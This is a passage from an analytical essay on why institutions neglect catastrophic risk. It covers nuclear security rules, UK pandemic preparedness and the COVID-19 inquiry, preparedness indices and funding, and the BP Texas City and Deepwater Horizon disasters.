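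According to the group, the proposal would no longer require security forces to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident. Three Mile Island released very little radiation, so a larger release could still do limited harm. The group does welcome stronger protection against the theft of a more highly enriched reactor fuel, which the NRC now considers more dangerous than it once did.

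The NRC estimates that the proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with almost all of the savings going to industry. Its summary gives no figure for any change in the chance of a successful attack. At the lower estimate, the savings are worth about $45 million a year. If a successful attack cost $100 billion, raising the yearly chance of one anywhere in the country by more than about 1 in 2,200 would outweigh those savings. The $100 billion is only an illustration, but whatever the true cost, no record of past attacks is long enough to detect such a small change. Because the savings are much easier to estimate than the risk, they have an advantage in any debate about cost.

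### Does a thin international regime mean weak protection?

Another possible explanation for the lag is that governments kept security national because they did not want to reveal their defences or give other countries a say over their police and armed forces. If so, the scarcity of international rules would be a poor measure of neglect. The American rules support this view. They required plants to employ ten armed responders and hold regular mock attacks, which a reader could not learn from any international agreement in INSAG's list.

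INSAG's account of responsibilities also suggests that governments had practical reasons to keep security separate from safety, even if they considered both equally important. A plant owner can manage most accident risks with its own engineers, but it needs the government's intelligence to know who might attack and may need the government's forces to stop them.

Secrecy explains less about the funding, because a government could pay for the IAEA's training and advice through the regular budget without revealing anything about its own guards. Sovereignty may explain it better, since a government that does not want an international body involved in security has little reason to give it a reliable income. But many governments have supported this work through voluntary payments, which suggests that they value it and want to control how much they spend.

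Secrecy cannot explain why engineers designed American reactors without considering security, or why one American security rule remained unfinished for 18 years. Officials could have shared information with people they trusted within the country. These examples are better evidence of neglect than the thin international regime is, but they come from one country and do not show that its plants were easy to attack.

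There is little sign that safety work crowded out security work. Much of it helped security, and the recent American changes have reduced requirements in both fields. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed dropping the principle that operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). Nieh denied that this would lower safety standards, while Lyman argued that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation. If the critics are right about both proposals, both result from pressure to build reactors faster and more cheaply.

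However, security receives less independent scrutiny than safety. Congress established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1957 to give the government expert advice on reactor safety. A 2026 rule states that the committee's reviews do not cover physical security, threat assessment or mock attacks, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule also ends some of the committee's safety work, including its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's research. The details of a plant's defences must remain secret, but a small group of independent experts with security clearance could examine them.

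Keeping security national also leaves countries exposed to weak protection elsewhere, however well they guard their own material. Thieves can steal nuclear material from whichever country guards it least well and take it across borders. NTI counts 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material and regards the rest as possible hiding places or transit routes. Governments with well-guarded sites therefore still have reason to care about security in other countries, and the IAEA's voluntary fund is one of the few ways they can pay for it.

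## Why did countries with strong public health systems meet COVID-19 unprepared?

In public health, everyday hazards and catastrophes are often the same kind of event on different scales. A local team that traces a measles patient's contacts does what a whole country must do to stop a new virus, but has to find dozens of people instead of millions. One might therefore expect a country with good routine public health to cope well with a pandemic.

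Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the UK had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, people in the UK and abroad had widely believed that it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. By March 2024, countries had reported more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and the true number was probably far higher.

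### What a pandemic adds to routine work

Routine public health includes vaccination, food safety, work on chronic disease and controlling small outbreaks. Pandemic preparedness means being ready to do some of this work very quickly for a whole population, against a disease that may be new. Several assets serve both purposes, but only to a limited extent.

| Asset | Routine use | What a pandemic adds |
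|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Tests for known infections | A test for a new virus, then mass testing |
| Contact tracers | Following up dozens or hundreds of people | Following up hundreds of thousands |
| Vaccination staff and cold storage | Regular immunisation | A campaign for the whole population |
| Hospital beds | Everyday patients | Spare beds, many of them in isolation |
| Protective equipment | Normal supplies | A large stockpile and a way to distribute it |
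| Vaccine research | Improving existing vaccines | Platforms, or methods that developers can adapt to a new virus |

An outbreak can outgrow a contact-tracing team within weeks. In February 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario reached 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts, or 13 per case. If cases doubled every four days, there would be 51,200 after forty days, and at the same ratio tracers would have about 666,000 contacts to find. A team that easily managed the first 650 would have far too few staff, even though its method was sound.

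Routine public health work also affects how much harm a pandemic does. Hallett notes that high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made Britain more vulnerable to COVID-19. Better prevention of chronic disease would therefore probably have saved lives, even without more contact tracers or hospital beds.

Preparedness money can also help with smaller emergencies. Trust for America's Health (2023), a non-profit group that campaigns for more public health funding, credits federal preparedness grants with building much of the warehousing, logistics and cold storage that US states used against COVID-19. The group's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) describes a more ordinary use in Washington state, which had spent its grant on planning and practising the delivery of medical supplies. During the 2023 wildfire season, the state could send out air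 cleaners within 24 hours of an order. Uses like this let officials show results from preparedness spending in years without a pandemic.

### A plan for influenza

The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Its planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those who fell ill would die. For the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that meant up to 837,500 deaths. The government aimed to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

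The planners thought a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain, so they prepared to manage its casualties. They relied on voluntary precautions and encouraged healthy people to live normally. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He hadn't changed the strategy in his 18 months in office before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming the doctrine he inherited. But Hallett also considered the failure to think about prevention a major flaw.

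In 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the National Health Service (NHS) created a separate programme that did aim to contain dangerous infections. It had four treatment centres for airborne diseases, with two beds each. Officials therefore had a plan to contain a handful of cases and a plan to endure an influenza pandemic, but none to contain a new disease that was spreading widely. COVID-19 was such a disease, and the inquiry never received an adequate explanation for the lack of a plan. American nuclear regulators had made a similar mistake when they studied large pipe breaks so closely that they neglected small leaks.

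Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, agreed that the government had been right to worry about influenza, but thought it was wrong to assume that the same preparations would suit a different respiratory virus. The government's senior scientific and medical advisers told the inquiry that nobody could write a plan for every possible disease. They recommended building general capabilities, such as testing and data systems, that officials could combine as needed.

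The UK's 2011 pandemic strategy went nine years without an update. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a pandemic. The government's response to COVID-19 will cost an estimated £376 billion or more. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a population staying at home for months. When the virus arrived, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown, with no guidelines on when to impose one.

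### Warnings and unfinished lessons

British officials had evidence that containment could work. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), another coronavirus disease, caused epidemics in several countries in 2002 and 2003. A 2005 report by Britain's Health Protection Agency found that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation had controlled SARS without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote in 2003 that Britain needed more local laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds, and that quick fixes in each crisis would not provide them.

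The World Health Organization (WHO) included SARS and MERS in its 2017 list of diseases that urgently needed research. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a name for an infection that nobody had yet discovered.

Britain's experience was more reassuring, with one confirmed case of SARS and a mild influenza pandemic in 2009. A review of the response to that pandemic warned that a more severe one would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner, but Hallett thinks the mild outcome gave governments a false sense of security.

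Exercise Alice produced 12 actions. They included a plan to expand testing for MERS, a briefing on South Korea's outbreak the year before, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but it neither produced the briefing on South Korea nor planned for quarantine.

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. When a committee of ministers met the following February, nobody mentioned that conclusion, and the committee never met again. It did set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which drafted emergency legislation and did some work on managing excess deaths. But in June 2020, 14 of the exercise's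 22 lessons had still not been fully implemented across the UK.

One reason was Operation Yellowhammer, the UK government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team paused everything except this work and a few essential activities. The readiness board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In Northern Ireland, officials stopped updating their plans for a surge in hospital and care patients and did not resume before COVID-19 arrived.

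Internal documents record the decision, so this is unusually direct evidence that other work displaced preparation for a catastrophe. But the other work was preparation for a different emergency, and routine public health had little to do with the displacement. The readiness board was also two years behind schedule, and Hallett concluded that it would have missed its deadline even without Operation Yellowhammer. The Department of Health had separately paused a study of East Asian quarantine methods to reduce its workload.

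Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Operation Yellowhammer had helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, stockpiled critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. These preparations were useful, but they could not replace a national test-and-trace system, which Britain had to build from scratch during the pandemic.

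### Did the advisers think alike?

Nine witnesses and one professional body told the inquiry that groupthink had weakened Britain's preparations. They meant that members of a group tended to think about the same things in the same way. Hallett partly agreed. She identified a shared belief that the country was well prepared, a shared decision to plan only for influenza, and a shared failure to consider in advance how well measures such as quarantine might work.

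Two witnesses rejected the explanation, including Claas Kirchhelle, the inquiry's expert on public health structures. He stressed that officials already knew the system's weaknesses well, but thought they had remembered the past too selectively to act on the warnings.

Both accounts have some support. Groupthink could explain why nobody held an exercise to test mass contact tracing or a lockdown. It explains less well why the department didn't finish carrying out written recommendations. Blaming groupthink also spreads responsibility widely, and several witnesses who did so, including a former prime minister and a former health secretary, had been in charge at the time.

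The way departments used their experts may have mattered as much as what those experts believed. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on a committee that advised the government on new respiratory viruses, said that ministers and officials had filled its agendas with tasks, which left no time to consider the unexpected. The chair of the committee on vaccines told the inquiry that, as far as he knew, the department had never asked his committee to plan for pandemics other than influenza, though the committee had the expertise.

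Jonathan Van-Tam, who once chaired Barclay's committee, defended the narrow remit. He thought advisory committees should answer the questions they receive, and departments should write better ones. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, preferred to reserve about 20% of a committee's time for subjects the government had not raised, and Hallett agreed with him. Van-Tam's approach depends on officials already knowing which danger to ask about, and Britain's officials were asking mainly about influenza.

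### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had a large outbreak of MERS in 2015 and quarantined about 17,000 people. It then built up spare hospital beds for isolation, rooms with ventilators and kidney dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. In January 2020 it detected COVID-19 cases early and isolated people who might spread the disease. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing quickly and restricted travel early.

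Britain had the scientific skill to develop a test but had not arranged to use it on a large scale. Duncan Selbie, who led Public Health England, the national public health agency, said the agency had taken no steps before the pandemic to expand laboratory capacity in an emergency and had only ever planned for a few hundred cases. Hancock accused the agency of refusing to use private laboratories. The department's most senior official, Christopher Wormald, said South Korea could contain far more cases of a dangerous disease than Britain could, and called this the key difference.

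The comparison shows persuasively what South Korea could do, but it is weaker evidence of how many lives the country's reforms saved. Hallett's account of the reforms relies heavily on evidence from Jeremy Hunt, a former British health secretary. Differences in border policy and in how people responded to the outbreak could also have affected the results.

South Korea may also have been lucky. Like Britain, it had prepared for a disease like the one in its last major outbreak, and the next pandemic happened to be another coronavirus. But laboratories and isolation beds are useful against many diseases, while Britain's plan to manage the deaths from influenza had few other uses.

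South Korea's experience fits the pattern among householders who buy insurance after an earthquake. A frightening outbreak gave it a reason to spend money, while Britain, with its single case of SARS, had no such reason. South Korea's new capacity proved useful after only five years, so its case is weak evidence of whether a government would maintain such capacity for decades. Taiwan is a more encouraging example, because about 17 years separated SARS from COVID-19.

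### A ranking that failed its first test

In October 2019 NTI and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also covered their health systems, compliance with international norms and general exposure to risk. The UK came second overall and first for rapid response.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between a country's score on the Index and either its speed in detecting COVID-19 or its death rate. They found the same for scores from the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment of countries' preparedness. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reports that most published tests had not supported the Index, and that some had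 found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

These results do not necessarily mean that preparation was useless, because a well-prepared country may record a larger share of its deaths. Suppose two countries have the same population. The first has 20,000 deaths and records 90% of them, while the second has 40,000 and records 30%. Official figures would show 18,000 deaths in the first and 12,000 in the second, even though twice as many people died in the second.

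*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) cites estimates that countries detected about 7% of infections worldwide and that true deaths were at least three times the reported number. It also found that countries with higher preparedness scores had more complete records. Studies that relied on reported deaths therefore made some countries look worse because they recorded a larger share of their deaths.

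Age differences between countries can distort the comparison in the same direction. Suppose a virus kills 5% of infected people over 70 and 0.1% of everyone else. If it infects all ages equally, about 0.84% of infected people will die in a country where 15% of the population is over 70, compared with about 0.25% where 3% is over 70. The older country would have more than three times the death rate even if both controlled infection equally well. Rich countries tend to have older populations and better laboratories, so a comparison that ignores age can make it look as if better laboratories don't reduce deaths.

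The date of a study also affected its result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the UK and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation. By July 2021 the correlation was −0.55, so countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

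A correlation of −0.55 means that the scores could account for about 30% of the variation in death rates (0.55² ≈ 0.30), but it does not show that preparation caused the difference. Vaccination had also begun by then, so the scores may partly have reflected how quickly countries could vaccinate people. That ability is a useful part of preparedness, but it would not have helped in spring 2020, before vaccines were available.

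Comparing American states avoids some of the differences between countries. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) tested whether two indices of state preparedness predicted deaths in three periods of 2020. In the first period, states with higher scores on either index reported more deaths from COVID-19. In the second, states with higher scores on one index had fewer deaths above the normal level (excess mortality). He found no other significant associations.

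The later studies show that the Index measured something real, but they do not make it a reliable forecast. A government can have good laboratories and trained staff and still use them late or follow a poor plan. The UK had the world's highest score for rapid response, yet its only national strategy assumed that it could not stop the virus. Bank capital ratios had a similar weakness in 2006, when they showed that banks met the rules but not which banks would fail. A better test of preparedness would be an exercise in which a health service had to trace 10,000 contacts in a week.

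### Did routine work take the money?

The United States pays for much of its local preparedness through grants that began in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001. They support 62 state, local and territorial health departments. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP)* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the grants are those departments' only federal source of public health preparedness funding.

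Grant amounts have fluctuated from the start. According to *Public Health Preparedness*, a CDC report, Alabama's grant rose from $14.9 million in 2002 to $15.6 million in 2003, then fell to $12.9 million in 2004. It was back up to $14.8 million in 2006 but fell to $13.0 million in 2007. Later national figures come from several sources that do not all count the same thing.

| US fiscal year | Amount | What the figure covers |
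|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Over $584 million | Preparedness grants awarded |
| 2021 | $840 million | CDC preparedness programmes |
| 2022 | $862 million | CDC preparedness programmes |
| 2023 to 2026 | $735 million each year | Annual budget for the grants |

The 2013 figure comes from *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, a federal summary. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from Route Fifty's *'Chronic Underfunding' of Public Health Threatens Lives in US, Report Finds* (2022) and seem to cover more than the grants, so the drop in 2023 may not be a real cut. The last row combines figures from Trust for America's Health with those in its 2024 and 2025 briefings. The president had requested $943 million for 2025. The budget did not rise with inflation, so it bought less each year.

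The decline was steeper over a longer period. Public Health Watch's *Chronic underfunding of public health threatens lives in US, report finds* (2022) reported that federal preparedness funding had fallen by half since 2002, after inflation. Funding for a separate hospital programme lost more than two-thirds of its value over two decades. Measuring from 2002 probably makes the decline look worse, because Congress was then responding to a recent attack.

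Routine public health budgets did not grow as preparedness budgets shrank, which suggests that routine work did not take this money. Trust for America's Health's *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System 2024* (2024) found that funding for core public health infrastructure had been flat for a decade while the population and its health risks grew. The group's president, Nadine Gracia, described a cycle in which politicians provide money during a crisis and let budgets stagnate afterwards, because people rarely notice public health work until there is an emergency. The cycle affects vaccination and anti-smoking programmes as well as preparedness.

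The American evidence therefore points more to neglect of both preparedness and routine work than to one crowding out the other. Preparedness may still have suffered more, but the two sets of figures cover different periods, so they are not enough to establish that. They also don't show how senior officials spent their time. Trust for America's Health wants Congress to raise the grants to $1 billion, so its view of adequate funding deserves some caution, though the budget figures are easy to check.

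Emergency money did little to correct the problem. Federal support for state and local health departments rose sharply in 2021, but Route Fifty reported that most of it was one-time funding that departments could not use to fill long-standing gaps. Like the IAEA's voluntary security fund, such money is hard to spend on permanent staff.

British hospitals provide stronger evidence that everyday care crowded out preparedness. The NHS ran at full capacity every winter because everyday patients needed nearly all of its beds, and empty beds look wasteful in an ordinary year. But routine care was not doing well at the expense of preparedness, since hospitals and social care were short of staff and much of the hospital infrastructure in England was not fit for purpose. More routine funding would probably have helped both routine care and preparedness, if managers could have kept some of the new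 capacity free.

### Preparedness after the pandemic

The pandemic has not led to steady public health funding in the United States, where routine work and emergency preparedness are again losing capacity together. Public Health Watch's *A weekly roundup of public health news* reports that the Trump administration cut thousands of positions at federal health agencies, including the CDC, in 2025. Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) warns that staff cuts and funding disruptions in 2025 and 2026 have weakened protection against preventable disease and injury as well as emergencies.

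The WHO's members adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them. Under the annex, countries would quickly provide samples and genetic data from dangerous new pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to about 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

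Richer and poorer countries disagree about how to share pathogen data. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that richer countries want scientists to have easy access to the data so that they can develop products fast. Researchers began work on COVID-19 vaccines quickly partly because Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome in early January 2020. Poorer countries want firm guarantees before they share anything, because they waited for vaccines while rich countries bought several times what they needed. Some poorer countries propose a closed database whose users would have to sign contracts with the WHO.

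Richer and poorer countries both accept that the danger is real, and they disagree mainly about who will benefit. Each side has a reason to hold out. Poorer countries have little left to bargain with once they hand over their data, and richer countries that promise a share of their vaccines may have to send doses abroad while their own voters are waiting.

The United States, a major member of the WHO, withdrew from it during the talks. The US government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks.

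Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026) explains that countries cannot consider ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex. Even if the talks succeed, the agreement will therefore not be in force before May 2027.

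## Why did good workplace safety records precede major oil and chemical disasters?

Preventing ordinary injuries teaches a refinery manager relatively little about preventing explosions, because the two have different causes. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from common accidents, such as a fall from a loose ladder. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and large releases of chemicals, which can happen when a pipe wears thin or a gauge fails. Routine work is better preparation for disasters in public health, where tracing measles contacts uses a skill that health workers would need in a pandemic.

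American companies measure personal safety by the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and 20 injuries a year, a rate of 1. Its managers improve training on ladders and protective clothing, and the rate falls to 0.5. Meanwhile they postpone maintenance, and the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 15 people rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.015 to 0.3 a year. But there is a 98% chance of no explosion in the following year, and if none happens, the injury record shows only the improvement.

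### Texas City

In early 2005, BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had an injury rate one-third of the industry average. On 23 March, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report two years later.

Operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the gauge showed about 8 feet, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack with an old, unsafe design. The liquid formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the vent system.

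A count of ordinary injuries could not have revealed the faulty gauge or the outdated stack, but BP had other evidence of both. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. There had also been eight earlier incidents involving the vent system, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. These events were precursors, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

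BP's managers had more reason to watch the injury rate than process safety. Until 2003, their bonuses depended partly on the share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed on time. BP then removed that measure from the bonus formula, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Over the same period, leaks and spills from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. BP was also cutting costs, so the change in bonuses may not have caused the decline, but the figures fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that people neglect unrewarded tasks.

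Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. Injuries counted against a manager immediately, while the consequences of neglected equipment might come "on someone else's watch". Three workers died at the refinery that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths, and BP's own rate counted a death the same as any other injury.

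Warnings did reach senior managers. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery predicted in its own safety plan that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. BP's executives had considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. The good record therefore didn't reveal the danger, and it also gave them a reason to ignore other warnings.

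After the explosion, BP appointed an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel's report found that BP, like other companies, had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). In a statement quoted by CBS News, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

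The panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries. This evidence is useful because investigators who study only plants that have exploded cannot tell whether the same faults are common elsewhere. A refinery could evidently have such faults for years without a disaster on the scale of Texas City. The panel did not assess other companies, so its findings cannot show whether BP was worse than its competitors. They do show that a low injury rate is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, but not that it is a bad sign.

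### What American inspectors looked for

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board considered these inspections important but found that they had reduced attention to rare catastrophes.

OSHA already knew that an industry with few ordinary accidents could still have a disaster. After an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in 1989, OSHA told the president that it would change its priorities to account for catastrophic risk, and noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer ordinary accidents than the rest of manufacturing. In 1992 it introduced a process safety rule, which it planned to enforce through long, detailed inspections.

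Few of those inspections took place. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal and state inspectors carried out 57 planned inspections in the eight industries OSHA had prioritized. Those industries had about 2,800 plants, so at that rate each plant would be inspected about once every 500 years. Federal inspectors carried out nine of the 57, none at an oil refinery. They also made 77 unplanned visits, usually after an accident or complaint, but these tend to be shorter and narrower.

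In the 1990s OSHA began collecting injury figures from individual workplaces, which helped it find the ones with the most injuries. The Board thought this had probably shifted inspections further towards ordinary injuries. This is some of the clearest evidence that routine work can crowd out work to prevent catastrophes, and it suggests that measuring routine harm better can make the problem worse.

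OSHA also had too few inspectors trained in process safety. One of its officials said that the country had only one fully trained and experienced inspection team, with three or four members. Enforcement was weak too. In the 20 years before the explosion, ten workers died in accidents at Texas City, and OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties there. In 1992 it cited a similar vent stack as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation after Amoco, which then owned the refinery, argued that the design met industry standards. More time for inspections would have achieved little if OSHA had kept withdrawing citations when companies objected.

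After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million. Inspectors could therefore find serious faults once they looked, but they still did not comprehensively inspect the refinery's other 29 units. The journalist Ashley Johnson reports in a 2010 article, *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, that OSHA stepped up its refinery inspections in 2007 and found many problems with equipment. Trade associations were still citing low injury rates as evidence that refineries had become safer.

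By 2025, the recipients had carried out all but one of the Board's 26 recommendations, according to ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary*. The remaining one is for OSHA to strengthen its rule on how companies review changes for their effect on safety. The Board had criticised the rule for not covering changes such as mergers and staff cuts, which had weakened process safety at Texas City.

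### The British alternative

British regulators require the operator of a plant with major hazards to submit a safety report explaining how it will prevent major accidents. Specialist inspectors, most of them engineers and scientists, then visit the plant. They need enough expertise to judge the operator's explanation.

The Chemical Safety Board compared this system with American ones in 2007:

| Regulator | Specialist staff | Planned inspections |
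|---|---|---|
| Federal OSHA | One fully trained team of three or four, plus a limited number of other qualified inspectors | Nine in about ten years, none at a refinery |
| California | Not given | Every refinery once a year |
| Contra Costa County, California | Five engineers | Each of 48 plants every three years |
| Britain | 105 inspectors | Every refinery once a year, for 80 to 150 days; all major-hazard sites every five years |

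The British system depends on inspectors with the time and knowledge to find the gaps in a company's safety report. The report itself is probably not the most important difference, because the American rule also required companies to analyse their hazards in writing. At Texas City, the people who did so judged it not credible that a tower would overfill, and nobody from OSHA challenged them. Staff at the refinery also often completed safety forms without doing the work the forms described, and a company could fill in a British safety report the same way.

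The Board treated the British system as a model, but it did not compare accident rates, so its evidence shows only that British inspectors were more active and leaves open whether British refineries were safer. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had several process accidents in 2000. British investigators concluded that the company lacked a strong overall strategy for preventing major accidents, and that it needed to measure process safety separately because injury rates were unreliable. The main problem at Texas City was the same. The investigators had identified it two years before the explosion there, but only after the accidents at Grangemouth, and BP did not act on their findings in Texas.

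### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig completing an exploratory well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven crew members died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped, according to Reilly (2011), who co-chaired the national commission on the disaster.

The commission concluded that BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean could have prevented the blowout. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the commission found their risk management failures so systematic that it doubted the safety culture of the entire industry. It also found that neither industry nor government had prepared adequately for the risks of deepwater drilling. The co-chairs thought a lack of major accidents had given the industry a false sense of security, much as years without a public injury had reassured nuclear regulators before Three Mile Island.

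The offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had conflicting duties. Congress expected it to keep drilling safe, but it also collected the government's income from oil leases and royalties. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's finding that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation in 1982.

The agency did not keep up with the industry's move into deeper water. Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602, but the number of inspectors did not grow to match. A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists, found that surprise inspections of deepwater rigs had fallen to about three a year. The 50 or so deepwater production platforms had received none since 2004, although the law required periodic unannounced visits.

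The agency's duty to collect revenue may explain part of this neglect, but other pressures would have weakened even an agency responsible only for safety. The agency's budget fell steeply in the 1990s, just as deepwater drilling began to surge, and the industry and sceptical political appointees repeatedly delayed or blocked stricter safety rules. Carrigan's study of the same agency also emphasised political pressure. After the disaster, the government split leasing and safety between two agencies, as the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) explains.

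### Making companies pay for the risk

Regulators may always know less about a well than the company drilling it. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called for better government oversight but considered it most important that the industry transform its own safety culture. Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed a way to give companies a financial reason to do so in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (2011). They argued that regulatory agencies pay too little to attract enough experts and face political pressure to be lenient.

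Ordinary liability cannot solve the problem, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $1 billion of assets drills a well that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. Expected damage is $20 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $1 million. It has no financial reason to spend $5 million a year on prevention, even if that would eliminate the danger. At the time of the BP spill, American law weakened the incentive further by limiting a firm's liability for damages to $75 million unless the firm had been grossly negligent or reckless. BP set up its $20 billion compensation fund under political pressure.

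Viscusi and Zeckhauser's proposal has two tiers. Under the first, the well's operator alone would be responsible for all the damage, whether or not anyone could prove negligence, a rule known as strict liability. The operator could agree with contractors to share the cost. Its liability would have no cap, and before drilling it would have to show that it had enough assets or insurance to pay for a major disaster. They suggested initially setting the required amount at the worst loss so far, which was about $20 billion for the Gulf.

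The second tier is a tax on the expected damage beyond that amount. Suppose an operator can pay $20 billion, and its well has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $60 billion of damage. That leaves $40 billion uncovered, an expected loss of $4 million a year. To avoid relying on officials' estimates, the government could invite insurers or other oil companies to bid to take on 5% of the uncovered risk. A bidder would expect to pay out $200,000 a year. If that were the lowest bid, the government would multiply it by 20 and charge the operator $4 million. An operator that halved the chance of a spill would save about $2 million a year.

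The tax only partly addresses the objection that losses from a catastrophe can exceed any firm's assets, because it could give the operator the right incentive and still leave victims uncompensated. After ten years, the tax in the example would have raised $40 million, a thousandth of the uncovered loss. Payments from many operators would build a larger fund, but if a disaster came early, taxpayers or victims would bear the losses the fund couldn't cover.

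The price would also be accurate only if the bidders judged the risk well, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that the probabilities of catastrophes are very hard to estimate. Before 2010, other oil companies might well have shared BP's false sense of security and bid too little. A bidder would also need $2 billion available to cover its 5%, or it would face the same weak incentive as the small drilling firm. This high financial requirement could exclude efficient smaller companies, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge.

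Texas City also suggests that liability can fail to prevent a disaster even when the company is rich enough to pay for it. The explosion caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses, so BP had a strong financial reason to prevent it, but it had left maintenance decisions to managers whose bonuses depended on budgets and injury rates. Unlimited liability might have led BP's directors to ask for better measures of process safety. But unless they also changed the bonuses, a manager who postponed repairs could still expect to have moved to another job before anything exploded.

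## Did giving catastrophic risk its own institution work?

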